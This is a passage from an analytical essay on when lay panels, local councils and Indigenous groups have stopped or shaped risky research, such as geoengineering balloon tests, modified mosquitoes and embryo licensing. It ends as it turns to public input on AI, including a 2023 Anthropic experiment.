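A refusal rate of 2.5 per cent is consistent with a committee that approves almost anything, but also with a strict committee whose applicants know the rules and do not spend months preparing applications that are certain to fail. The HFEA publishes the decision tree its committee follows. The committee refused three applications in 2004 and one in the following ten years, which might equally mean that applicants had learned what would pass or that the committee had grown more lenient.

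Some proposals fail without being refused. Under the Act, the HFEA need not consider an application until the applicant has supplied enough information, so a weak one can stall indefinitely without being counted as a refusal. Others never reach the HFEA. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, says the 14-day limit discourages scientists from planning projects that come anywhere near it, because permission and funding become harder to get. The charity wants the limit extended, so it has a reason to stress this.

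The number of changes a committee demands is better evidence, provided someone records what the changes were. The HFEA says it often asks scientists to amend their applications, especially the leaflets for people donating eggs, sperm or embryos. Clearer leaflets protect donors, but they hardly show that lay members have altered the research. A list of withdrawn applications would also help, as would the drafts that scientists discuss with HFEA staff before they apply. If lay and specialist members regularly voted differently, that would suggest the lay seats affect the result.

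A more direct method is to send a committee a study it ought to reject. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that it had submitted a fictitious surgical study to three private boards that review research on people. US rules require such boards to include at least one nonscientist. Two rejected the study and one approved it. The test was tiny, but unlike approval statistics, it shows whether each board decided correctly, because the investigators knew beforehand that the study should be rejected.

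The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tried something similar with real proposals in 2001. They took 150 proposals that animal research committees at 50 American universities and colleges had already judged, and had a second committee judge each one. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. At least for those committees, this weakens the more charitable explanation of low refusal rates, that applicants adapt to the committee's standard, because they can do so only if they can tell what the standard is.

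## When have local people stopped outdoor experiments?

A licensing committee can approve laboratory work without the neighbours noticing, but an outdoor experiment needs a site, such as an airfield, a harbour or an island, that somebody lives on or owns. Local opposition helped to stop a Harvard balloon flight in Sweden in 2021, and a city council in California ended a test of cloud-brightening equipment in 2024. Campaigners delayed a British balloon test, but a patent dispute did more to make its team abandon it. In the Florida Keys, the people closest to a planned release of modified mosquitoes voted against it, and the mosquitoes were released on other islands in the same county. Few of these decisions came from lay deliberation. The most careful lay deliberation took place in the British case, and the participants were willing to let the test go ahead.

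### The SPICE balloon

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the planet. One proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Critics fear damage to the ozone layer, disrupted weather patterns, and sudden warming if the spraying stopped. Many also think governments would use the prospect of a technical fix to avoid cutting emissions.

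The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project, known as SPICE, won £1.6 million of British public money after a research workshop in 2010. Most of the work used computers and laboratories. The only outdoor part was a plan to fly a balloon over Norfolk, in the east of England, and pump about 150 litres of water through a one-kilometre hose attached to it. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and its tether moved in the wind.

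The research councils withheld the money for this test until the team had satisfied a review panel on five criteria, one of which concerned public views. Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, describe the workshops they ran for the panel. Thirty-two people each attended for a day and a half in Cardiff, Norwich or Nottingham. Recruiters approached them in public places and did not mention geoengineering, so people could not volunteer because they already supported or opposed it.

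On the first day the participants learned about four kinds of geoengineering and were broadly negative about stratospheric particles. On the second day they heard about the balloon and put their own questions to an engineer from the team. Some asked whether the gas might burn, as the Hindenburg's did. One thought it a waste of money to test a delivery system before anyone knew whether the particles worked. Almost all were willing to let the test proceed if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with the technology it was meant to support.

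The panel met in June 2011 and accepted that the team had met the requirement for public engagement. It also asked the team to consult interested organisations and to plan how it would communicate with people living near the site, who were to be informed but not given a vote. The workshops were lay deliberation tied to a real gate, because the panel controlled the money. But the participants agreed to the experiment, so it is unknown whether the panel would have stopped it if they had objected.

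Organised opponents had more effect on the timetable. After the team announced a flight for October 2011, 60 organisations signed a petition against the test, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, promoted the petition and called the project "the Trojan Hose". The research council postponed the flight, and winter weather then ruled it out until spring.

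In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Its leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, gave three reasons in *Testbed news* (2012), a post on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer. First, no international rules existed for such experiments, and he personally felt that the test was premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and most of the team learned the details only a year into the work. Third, discussing these issues properly would take time, and the results would be less useful the later they came, so delaying the test further would amount to cancelling it.

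The two applicants were Hugh Hunt, a SPICE engineer at Cambridge, and Peter Davidson, who had been a mentor at the workshop that gave rise to the project. Cressey reports in *Canceled* that Davidson said he had told the main funder about the application, and that Hunt promised any income to climate charities. Nobody suggested that either had acted improperly, but funders require applicants and assessors to declare such interests.

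Pidgeon and colleagues give the patent as the primary cause of the cancellation. The petition probably contributed indirectly, because without the postponement the balloon might well have flown in October 2011, before the patent dispute became public. Some workshop participants had also voiced unprompted suspicion of commercial interests, which anticipated the dispute better than their questions about the Hindenburg did. The rest of SPICE continued.

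### Harvard's flight from Kiruna

In Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), the chemist Frank Keutsch and the physicist David Keith wanted to release small amounts of calcium carbonate or sulphates from a balloon with propellers and measure how the particles behaved. Harvard appointed an external advisory committee in 2019. The team planned to begin by testing the balloon without particles in June 2021 from Esrange, a launch site near Kiruna in northern Sweden.

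Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and the neighbouring part of Russia. Nobody on the project had consulted them. The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations across the region, heard about the flight in February 2021 from the Indigenous Environmental Network, an American group that campaigns against geoengineering. In *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Council and Swedish environmental organisations warned of "catastrophic consequences" from the technology and demanded that the flight not take place. They also wanted no research of this kind until there was full global consensus that it was acceptable, a condition at least as hard to meet as the one the Washington summit had set for heritable genome editing.

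The flight needed a recommendation from Harvard's committee and final approval from the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs Esrange. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (7 March 2021), the company promised to fly only if the test was legal and "ethically appropriate". On 31 March it cancelled the flight, saying that scientists were divided over geoengineering. The committee recommended suspending all test flights in Sweden until it had heard from the Swedish public, including Indigenous people, and Keutsch's team agreed.

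The company did not name the Saami as its reason. It had also been talking to Swedish authorities and experts, and several environmental groups had written to it before the Council did. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the Council's campaign, concludes that the intervention contributed directly to the cancellation. The timing supports that, since the company dropped a scheduled flight five weeks after the Council's letter. This was a protest by an organisation entitled to speak for the Saami, not lay deliberation. The Council's vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, said that its members had reacted "quite instinctively" when they learned what solar geoengineering was.

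The cancelled flight only partly explains why the project ended three years later. The promised consultation in Sweden never took place. A former chair of the advisory committee recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that the committee and the researchers struggled over who should lead the consultation. Because Harvard had created the committee years after the project started, outsiders suspected that its purpose was to justify the experiment. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement, Shaw and Stock write that work was suspended in August 2023 and that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment. Keutsch told reporters in March 2024 that it was time to focus on other research. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the shutdown to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous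 residents. Keith's move to the University of Chicago in 2023 may also have played a part.

The opposition was especially damaging because the team had few other launch options. According to the Keutsch Group, it needed an operator that could carry 600 kilograms to about 20 kilometres in light winds and bring the equipment down on land. One American company had already withdrawn because it could not obtain launch services, and no other could offer a flight in early summer 2021.

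Indigenous groups do not always refuse such work. Australian researchers tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the Manduburra, the traditional owners, who sent an observer. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts this with the treatment of the Saami and argues that seeking consent made the difference. It probably helped, but the Australian project also aimed to protect the reef beside the local people, while SCoPEx offered Kiruna no benefit beyond what it offered everyone else.

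### Salt spray in Alameda

The city council of Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, had more direct power because the city was the landlord. On 2 April 2024, University of Washington scientists began spraying tiny particles of sea salt across the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that now houses a museum. They were testing a device for marine cloud brightening, which would use such particles to make clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight. According to Urban@UW, it was the first outdoor test of such a device in the United States.

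After newspapers described the experiment, the city told the researchers to stop. It announced this on Facebook on 4 May, citing possible health concerns, and also held that the work violated the museum's lease. According to the City of Alameda's *City responds to questions*, the city was checking the chemicals in the spray but had no indication that the earlier spraying had endangered anyone. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that the city's experts then found that the tests posed little or no risk. After midnight on 5 June, the five councillors still voted unanimously to end the tests.

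The stated reason for the pause was health, but health concerns don't explain the vote well unless the councillors distrusted their own experts. The lease gave them legal grounds for their decision. The former SCoPEx chair, who thought the experiment was well designed, partly attributed the decision to the lack of an open process for involving the city.

Of the climate cases, Alameda's comes closest to the Cambridge hearings of 1976, because elected lay people decided in public after receiving an expert assessment. They also stopped work that was already under way, which Cambridge's councillors mostly did not. But Cambridge handed the question to a board of residents who spent 100 hours on it, while Alameda went from a pause to a final refusal in about a month, and no citizen panel considered the conditions under which the spraying might resume.

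### ARIA's consultation rules

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has tried to involve local people before a dispute begins. Its climate cooling programme supports 21 projects, some with outdoor tests. Teams must publish an environmental assessment before any test starts and go through five phases of engagement. In the first phase, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, a team works out what the experiment needs, approaches landowners, local authorities and public bodies at possible sites, and looks for ways to design the test with local people.

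An independent oversight committee then judges whether the team's engagement with residents was sufficient and meaningful. It does not judge whether residents agreed, so a team could in principle consult a town thoroughly, meet firm opposition and still receive funding. The committee can recommend that ARIA deny funding and can criticise ARIA's decisions publicly, but ARIA has the final say.

In December 2025 ARIA (2025) released funding for a set of outdoor experiments, subject to conditions. One project, already under way in northern Canada, pumps seawater from beneath the ice and spreads it on top to freeze. SRM360 reports that these tests will run over three winters, until 2027-28. Another project is at the Great Barrier Reef, where the researchers already had a site and relationships with the community. ARIA says all the remaining outdoor teams are in the earliest stage of planning,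 with no British location confirmed. The rules have therefore not yet been tested by local objections in Britain.

### New Zealand's pause on field trials

Field trials of modified organisms raised similar disputes earlier, and New Zealand handled them nationally. In 2000 its Labour-led government, which relied on Green votes, set up a Royal Commission on Genetic Modification. Sir Thomas Eichelbaum, a former chief justice, chaired it, and the other members were a family doctor, a bishop and a biomedical scientist. While the commission worked, researchers and companies agreed to a voluntary moratorium on new applications to release modified organisms and, with some exceptions, to test them in the field.

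The commission held hearings and public meetings around the country and met with Māori communities. It received more than 10,000 written public submissions, the great majority of them against genetic modification. In July 2001 it nevertheless recommended keeping the country's options open and proceeding carefully, case by case. That October the government let field trials resume under tighter controls, and parliament then barred commercial releases until October 2003.

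The process was partly lay deliberation, since three of the four commissioners did not work in the field and all four heard evidence at length. As in Cambridge, politicians secured the pause, and the people who then studied the evidence did not want it to become a ban, even though the submissions, counted as votes, favored one. The halt on trials lasted about sixteen months. How much it set back research depended on how many applications researchers held back, which is hard to count because of the agreement itself.

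### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

Residents of the Florida Keys voted on a proposed mosquito release in 2016. The British company Oxitec wanted to shrink the population of *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads Zika and dengue, by releasing males with a gene that kills their offspring. In August, the FDA approved a trial at Key Haven, a suburb of about 1,000 people near Key West. Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district put two questions on the November ballot, one for Key Haven and one for all of Monroe County.

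| Voters | For the trial | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 | 419 |
| Monroe County | 23,218 | 16,912 |

The figures come from Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*. Neither vote was binding. The district's elected board would decide, and three of its five seats were up for election the same day (WLRN, 2016). Soon afterwards, the board voted three to two to approve a contract with Oxitec. Its chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, but he expected the board to find another site.

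The trial did go ahead, but only years later. Oxitec developed a new version of its mosquito, and responsibility passed from the FDA to the Environmental Protection Agency, which approved a trial in 2020. The board agreed that August, and the first releases began in spring 2021 on Cudjoe, Ramrod and Vaca Keys. The new insect and the change of regulator explain most of the delay.

Key Haven's ballot moved the trial but did not stop it. A referendum also falls short of lay deliberation because voters need not hear any evidence, and in this one the company's supporters campaigned with signs and mailed leaflets. According to Goodman, quoted in Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*, only two precincts in the county voted against the mosquitoes. If so, most people at the new sites had probably voted in favour, but that vote took place more than four years before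 the trial and concerned a different insect.

### Mice for Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, let residents decide much earlier. Lyme disease is common on the Massachusetts islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, and ticks pick up the bacterium that causes it mainly by biting infected white-footed mice. His project, Mice Against Ticks, would release hundreds of thousands of mice engineered to resist the infection and pass that resistance to their young. Esvelt and his colleagues promised from the start to go ahead only if the islanders agreed.

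Residents' preferences have already led the team to use only DNA from white-footed mice if possible. That rules out a gene drive, a genetic device that spreads a trait through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. Residents also raised possible ecological effects that the scientists had not anticipated. The team plans to release the mice in spring, when the wild population is low, so that the total should not exceed its normal autumn peak.

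Malcolm MacNab, the chairman of Nantucket's health board, thought it would be unfair for the board to decide. MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme* reports that he wanted the question to go to Town Meeting, the New England assembly where a town's voters debate and settle its business in person. That would be closer to lay deliberation than Florida's ballot was, although a single evening's debate is much shorter than a citizens' jury. The project would need federal and state approval as well as the islanders' agreement.

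The promise has not yet been tested. According to MIT Media Lab, a vote was perhaps five to ten years away if all went to plan, and in June 2026 FOX 5 Atlanta's *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* (2026) described researchers as still exploring the idea. The team planned to hold its first field trials on a small, uninhabited, privately owned island, with no residents to ask. No law would bind the scientists to the promise, but they made it so publicly, on islands whose cooperation they need for years, that breaking it would probably end the project.

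### May a small community say no for everyone?

If the Key Haven vote had been binding, 419 people could have blocked a trial that 23,218 of their neighbours wanted. The trial targeted a mosquito that carries disease well beyond one suburb. A community also has a reason to refuse an experiment it thinks worthwhile, because it will share in the knowledge if another community hosts the test. If every town reasoned this way, none would host it. Arthur D. Little gave this warning about the Cambridge ban on nerve agents.

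Defenders of local control argue that neighbours bear a risk that others who benefit from the research do not. This argument is strong for experiments that release living things. Key Haven's residents would have had the mosquitoes in their gardens, and nobody could have recaptured every engineered mouse released on Nantucket. The argument is weaker for the climate tests. SPICE would have sprayed two bathfuls of water, the Kiruna flight would have released nothing, and Alameda's own experts found that the salt posed little danger. People in these places objected mainly to where the research might lead or to how the researchers had treated them.

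Those objections may be right, but they are not especially local. A failed attempt to cool the planet could hurt a farmer in Kenya as badly as a herder in Kiruna, but only the herder had a launch site nearby. The Saami Council's allies reply that a United Nations declaration gives Indigenous peoples the right to grant or withhold consent to projects on their lands, however small the hazard. *Dimming the midnight sun?* also argues for refusing early, because developers who have already spent a lot of money seldom turn back. The farmer in Kenya has no international body to appeal to, and Watson cited the lack of one as a reason for cancelling his own test. Until such a body exists, a launch site is one of the few places where an objection to the whole enterprise can have any effect, even if this gives the nearest residents more than their share of influence.

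It can also be unclear who speaks for the residents. An ocean fertilisation experiment off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia, had the consent of one of the islands' two Haida band councils, but many Haida thought the organisers had acted in bad faith.

A local veto also has limited power, because a project needs only one willing host. When one suburb refused Oxitec, the company could still look elsewhere in the county. But SCoPEx depended on a handful of balloon operators, so losing one launch site prevented it from flying that summer and may have ended the project.

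The effect on researchers' openness may matter more than any single refusal. Keith said after the Swedish episode that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way", and the former SCoPEx chair fears that others will reach the same conclusion. A community can refuse only if it knows about the experiment, so vetoes most affect the teams that announce their plans. But secrecy can also provoke governments to act. Alameda's council acted against an experiment that residents had read about in the newspapers. In 2022 an American startup, Make Sunsets, released balloons of sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California without asking permission. The Mexican government responded that it would prohibit solar geoengineering nationwide.

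## What separates the gates that held from those that did not?

A letter from the Saami Council did more to stop research than any genome editing jury did in four days of deliberation. The table compares sixteen cases on factors that might explain such differences. Delay is the time researchers appear to have lost because of the process.

| Case | Lay or mixed body | Who had to act | Source of force | Work ready? | Result | Delay | Moved elsewhere? |
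|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge pause, 1976–77 | City council | Harvard and MIT | Threat of a city law | Only at MIT, from December | High-containment work paused | About six weeks at MIT | Possibly one researcher |
| Cambridge rules, 1977 | Appointed residents | City council | City law | Yes, at MIT | Allowed on conditions | Unmeasured | Some cloning, to Britain |
| Cambridge nerve agents, 1984 | Council, with an expert committee | Health commissioner | Public health law | Running | Banned | Open-ended, after 17 months in court | Military bases could do it |
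| US gene therapy review, to 1997 | Committee with some lay members | NIH director | Federal money | Yes | Over 100 trials approved | Unmeasured | One doctor went abroad |
| Swedish animal experiments | Committees, half lay | The committees | Law | Yes | Few refusals | Unmeasured | Unknown |
| Danish biotechnology, 1987 | Volunteer panel | Parliament | Research budget | Unknown | No money for altering whole animals | Up to four years | Private money allowed |
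| British embryo licences | Board with a lay majority | The board | Criminal law | Yes | 4 refusals in 162 decisions | 14 months in one dispute | Embryo models need no licence |
| British modified plants, 1994 | Volunteer panel | Nobody | None | Under way | No visible change | None | No |
| French modified crops, 1998 | Recruited panel | Nobody | None | Under way | Policy kept | None from the panel | No |
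| New Zealand field trials, 2000–01 | Four commissioners | Government | Voluntary agreement | Unclear | Resumed under tighter rules | About 16 months | Unknown |
| SPICE balloon, 2011–12 | Recruited workshops | Funders' panel | Grant | Nearly | Participants agreed, team cancelled | Never flew | No |
| Germline summits, 2015–23 | Expert organisers | Nobody | Professional norms | Not safely | One scientist went ahead | Unknown | Proposed |
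| Genome editing juries, 2021–22 | Jurors chosen by quota | Nobody | None | No | Jurors favoured research | None | No |
| Florida mosquitoes, 2016 | Local ballot | Mosquito board | Elections | Yes | Other site used | Four years, mostly for other reasons | Nearby islands |
| Swedish balloon, 2021 | Saami Council | Space company | Launch site | Yes | Cancelled | Never flew | No other launch that summer |
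| Alameda salt spray, 2024 | City council | City council | Lease | Running | Ended | Open-ended | Unknown |

### Control over something researchers need

The open-ended stops all depended on someone who controlled something the researchers needed. Cambridge's health commissioner could close a laboratory, Alameda was the landlord, and the Swedish Space Corporation ran the launch site. The British and French panels on modified crops had no such control and did not stop anything.

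The Cambridge pause of 1976 fits less neatly because Harvard and MIT complied with a request, though the city council could have passed a law and did so seven months later. A harder case is Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company. *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) cites a report that the firm rethought its research after a 1992 Danish panel deplored redesigning animals to withstand existing farming systems but accepted genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. The company then wanted to concentrate on work more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to make drugs for severe human illnesses. No law or grant forced the change. Drugs may also have been more profitable, so it is uncertain how much the panel influenced the decision.

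Control alone does not produce refusals. Britain's embryo regulator can make an experiment illegal by withholding a licence, and it seldom does.

### A duty to answer

The government of British Columbia bound itself unusually tightly to lay advice. In 2004 an assembly of 160 randomly selected citizens considered how the province should elect its legislature, and the government had promised in advance to put any change they proposed to a referendum. It kept the promise, and the proposal narrowly failed. In New South Wales, by contrast, the drinks industry reportedly got the premier to promise that no law on container deposits would follow, whatever a citizens' jury recommended.

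An authority that needs a way out of a dispute may follow a lay panel's decision even if it has no duty to. In 2000, after a plan to reorganise Leicester's hospitals provoked a petition with 150,000 signatures, a citizens' jury accepted the plan's principle but picked a different hospital for the change. The health authority adopted the jury's choice, and one administrator said the plan would not have got through without the jury.

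*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018), the largest test, traced 571 proposals from 39 local participation processes in Spain. Councils carried out 36 per cent in full, rejected 32 per cent, and changed or partly carried out the rest. A proposal had a 46 per cent chance of full implementation if both the governing politicians and the responsible officials strongly supported it, and 17 per cent otherwise. Proposals that challenged existing policy had a 26 per cent chance of full implementation, compared with 42 per cent for those that did not.

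Design also mattered. Proposals from participatory budgeting, in which the council sets money aside beforehand, had a 51 per cent chance of being accepted, compared with 30 per cent for other processes. Most of these proposals concerned small local matters, so the percentages do not carry over to laboratories. But a demand to halt research that officials support challenges existing policy almost by definition, and proposals that challenged existing policy were the ones councils most often turned down.

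### Timing, and what happens in the meantime

Having a decision pending seems to matter more than deliberating early. Alameda and Cambridge both ended experiments that were already running, while the British panel of 1994 met early and changed nothing. Early refusal does look easier, since nobody has yet spent much money, and the Saami Council objected before the Swedish balloon had flown.

A halt already in force gives a panel time and researchers a reason to cooperate. Cambridge's pause did this in 1976, and Congress had tried something similar in 1974. As Cook-Deegan recounts, Congress barred most research on living fetuses before or after an induced abortion until a new national bioethics commission had made recommendations. Many opponents expected the commission to whitewash the research, while many scientists expected it to shut down valuable work. The commission let most fetal research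 continue under conditions.

These halts did not lead to refusals, however. Work resumed in Cambridge and New Zealand too, and the halt itself caused most of the delay. The rule that applies before a decision can therefore matter more than the decision. When the US Ethics Advisory Board lapsed, a field lost its federal funding although no panel had rejected it. In the nerve agent case, by contrast, the company could keep working during the lawsuit.

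### The question and the experts

The Cambridge board had to judge one level of laboratory containment, and it produced conditions the council could write into law. The French panel of 1998 also had a limited subject, but nobody had to use its answer.

A narrow question can also rule out the answer that opponents want. Levidow (2022) argues that participatory exercises on agricultural biotechnology helped hold governments accountable for how they regulated it, but not for choosing to pursue it. Organisers wanted to discuss how to make the crops safe or acceptable, while some participants disputed that this was the problem. The Saami Council rejected the narrow question and treated a test flight that would have released nothing as part of an entire technology. The flight did not happen.

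Disagreement among experts gives lay people a reason to step in. Cambridge's councillors could point to Nobel laureates on opposite sides, and the Swedish Space Corporation cited divisions among scientists as its reason for cancelling. Yet Alameda's council ended the salt spray tests after its own experts had found little or no risk, and the French panel gained no power even though scientists publicly disagreed about modified crops.

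### A permanent body, and somewhere else to go

When research is allowed under conditions, someone has to check that the conditions are met. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research holds partly because a permanent regulator enforces it, whereas Cambridge's first rules lapsed unnoticed. A refusal is easier to maintain. Alameda did not need a committee to enforce its decision to keep the sprayer off the ship. A permanent body can still lack power over research, as the Danish Board of Technology did. It ran conferences for more than two decades and never had a veto over an experiment.

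The contrast between Harvard's balloon and the Florida mosquitoes suggests that research is easier to stop when it is hard to move. The nerve agent ban does not fit this pattern well, since it held even though the tests could move.

A gate's effectiveness also depends on researchers' willingness to comply. Cook-Deegan concluded that moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may break them, as Martin Cline did in 1980. He thought more people would have broken the recombinant DNA rules if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. He expected scientists to accept a temporary slowdown, "for a few laps under the caution flag", but doubted they would accept a permanent one.

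### How much sixteen cases can support

Stopping research that is ready to run seems to require someone who controls something the researchers need and is willing to refuse it. No case in the table contradicts this, though Novo Nordisk comes close. Slowing a whole field probably also requires that the work be hard to move elsewhere. The other conditions only help, and several of them mostly help a panel set terms.

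This judgement rests on very few cases. Apart from the licensing refusals, work that was ready clearly stopped in only four. The stop at MIT lasted about six weeks. The stops in Cambridge, Sweden and Alameda were open-ended, and none of them followed long study by a lay panel. The panels that studied the evidence for longest usually faced research that was not ready or had no pending decision to influence, so nobody knows whether they would have refused it. With only four stops to test eight explanations, a single new case could change the ranking.

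The published record is also skewed towards successes. Spada and Ryan's *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation* covers seven political science journals over about ten years. About 64 per cent of the empirical articles on deliberation described best practice, while only seven articles, about 4 per cent, studied what their authors considered failures. None of those seven appeared in the five leading journals. One researcher did all the coding, so the shares are rough, but the imbalance is large. Spada and Ryan attribute it to editors' preference for positive results and to the position of evaluators, who may have to sign confidentiality agreements and depend on organisers for access.

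People tend to pick exemplary cases, and *Lessons From Democratic Innovations* cites Ireland's abortion assembly while conceding that it is one. Research disputes add another bias, because the news covers bans but not routine approvals. Projects quietly dropped for fear of a hearing leave even less trace. *Impacts of citizens' assemblies*, a page on a site that promotes them, counts more than 700 deliberative panels worldwide since 2004. Only a handful of the panels in the table date from that period.

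### Can lay people judge research?

Readers may reasonably ask how a nurse or a structural engineer could estimate the chance that a bacterium escapes from a laboratory. Most studies of lay competence concern public policy, but they measure whether people can follow and weigh an argument.

In 2009 the EuroPolis deliberative poll brought citizens from across the European Union to Brussels. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, scored the recorded discussions on qualities such as whether speakers gave reasons, considered the common good and respected other positions. Some participants scored high on every standard, and people changed their opinions more often when the discussion contained reasoned arguments. But working-class participants were less likely to reach a high standard, so a panel may give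 more weight to its confident, educated members even when it includes people of all classes. Design can help, as Veri and Niemeyer (2025) note in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* that group-building activities at the start are crucial to improving participants' reasoning.

Panels can also inform people who did not take part. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a group of voters spends four or five days on a ballot measure, hears from both sides and neutral experts, and writes a one-page guide. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, pooled experiments on 13 such panels in five states, with more than 10,000 respondents. Those who read the one-page guide answered factual questions about the measure more accurately than those who saw only the official voter guide or nothing. The gains were similar across many groups,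 but slightly smaller for ethnic minorities and some income brackets.

Neither study tested a technical hazard. The best evidence on technical hazards is still the Cambridge board. Leading scientists on both sides praised its work. Specialists are also an imperfect standard of comparison, since American animal research committees reached inconsistent verdicts.

The objection is much stronger against quick decisions such as Alameda's. A council may have good reasons to refuse a safe experiment, such as a breach of lease, but it should give those reasons instead of relying on health fears.

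### Who picks the members and the witnesses?

Appointment is easy to abuse. Goodin and Dryzek ask that a panel substantially include the social characteristics and initial opinions found in the wider society, though not in exact proportion. The Cambridge review board did not meet this standard because the city manager deliberately kept committed partisans off it. A lottery with quotas would have come closer, although people could still have declined the invitation.

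Appointed residents, volunteers and jurors chosen by quota all tended to accept research subject to conditions. Perhaps the way organisers choose members matters less than critics fear, or perhaps something common to most of the panels, such as sponsors who favoured the research, pushed them the same way. We cannot tell which from these cases, because no two panels had the same question and witnesses but different methods of choosing members.

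Britain came close to such a comparison in 2003 with "GM Nation?", a national debate on genetically modified food. Anyone could attend its roughly 675 open meetings. As a check, the organisers also convened ten small groups that each met for two full days, a fortnight apart. The main message from both was caution, which suggests that activists had not simply manufactured the result of the open meetings.

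Choosing jurors by lottery does not ensure a balanced set of witnesses. Harvard helped to arrange the speakers at the Cambridge hearings, and Australia's genome editing jurors wanted to hear more critics. Letting opponents of the research choose some of the witnesses would be an easy remedy and would make a favourable verdict more convincing.

### Does delay cost lives, or only move the work?

Suppose a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year. If a six-week laboratory pause delays it by six weeks, about 115 people die who would have lived. Cook-Deegan's history gives this objection to pauses some support. Looking back, he judged that rigid federal limits on recombinant DNA would have been a serious error, because the technique proved enormously useful and the feared hazards turned out not to be substantial.

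The other complaint, that restrictions only move research, partly offsets this one. If the work continues elsewhere, patients wait less, but the restriction also protects fewer people. A restriction causes the most deaths when it is effective everywhere and the danger turns out to be small. Nobody can know the size of the danger in advance, so it makes sense to prefer restrictions that are easy to lift.

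Cook-Deegan contrasts Germany, which banned inherited genetic changes by statute, with the American review committee, which said only that it would not "at present" consider proposals for them. The committee could allow a promising treatment simply by announcing a new policy, but Germany would have had to amend its law.

A short restriction may also prevent a longer one. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the premature cloning of the insulin gene in San Francisco had become public in the spring of 1977, Congress might have passed a stricter and less flexible law. In his view, faith in scientists' self-regulation arguably did the most to weaken demands for legislation. Feldman and Lowe make a stronger claim about Cambridge's biotechnology industry, but the evidence for it is mixed. None of this shows that delay is harmless, since Cambridge's pause held up little research mainly because so few laboratories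 were ready.

### Do panels mainly win acceptance for decisions already made?

Critics suspect that governments hold these exercises to make a settled policy look consensual. The verdicts offer some evidence for this, since most panels allowed research on conditions that its supporters could accept. French ministers in 1998 followed the advice that suited them, and the Spanish figures show the same selectiveness on a larger scale.

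Researchers have not tested the suspicion enough. *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020) reviewed 212 publications on what such panels change. Many compared recommendations with later decisions, but only 13 looked for lasting changes in how governments make policy. One of those revisited six Canadian citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into people. Interviews a decade later showed that health officials had adopted new standards for consulting the public, an effect that a count of accepted recommendations would not capture.

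Whether a panel failed also depends on its purpose. According to Hendriks's *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005), the Danish conferences aimed to help policymakers understand the social setting of new technologies and to stimulate informed public debate. Their organisers never promised a veto. The critics' charge is fairer when a sponsor presents a panel's verdict as public consent to a particular experiment.

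Participants sometimes refuse what a sponsor wants. After the September 2001 attacks, thousands of New Yorkers discussed six plans for rebuilding the World Trade Center site. They found all six inadequate, largely because the plans included too much office space, and within weeks the agencies promised a new programme. Planners later gradually returned to commercial priorities. In Britain, ministers who favoured genetically modified crops hoped that "GM Nation?" would endorse them, but the organisers reported that people grew more concerned as they engaged with the subject. The government kept its case-by-case approvals but failed to shift policy in favour of the crops.

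In the genome editing juries the opposite happened, and members became keener over four days, so deliberation does not seem to lead inherently to approval. One obvious difference is that the juries heard about children with genetic diseases, while the British public heard about food it could already buy unmodified. Even in "GM Nation?", people wanted more research. They objected to early commercial growing of GM crops and did not trust the government and multinational companies to manage it.

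## What have lay people been allowed to decide about AI?

Members of the public have helped write rules for chatbots, advised a county on how its staff should use AI, and pressed local councils to block data centres. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have asked a lay panel whether a company should build a more powerful AI system. Some people have proposed a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development, but none has met. Decisions about data centres come closest, because companies train and run their models there. Elected councils made those decisions quickly, and mostly out of concern for electricity, water and land.

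### How a chatbot should behave

AI companies have sponsored most of the exercises and asked about the behaviour of models they were going to build anyway. The best documented is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology.

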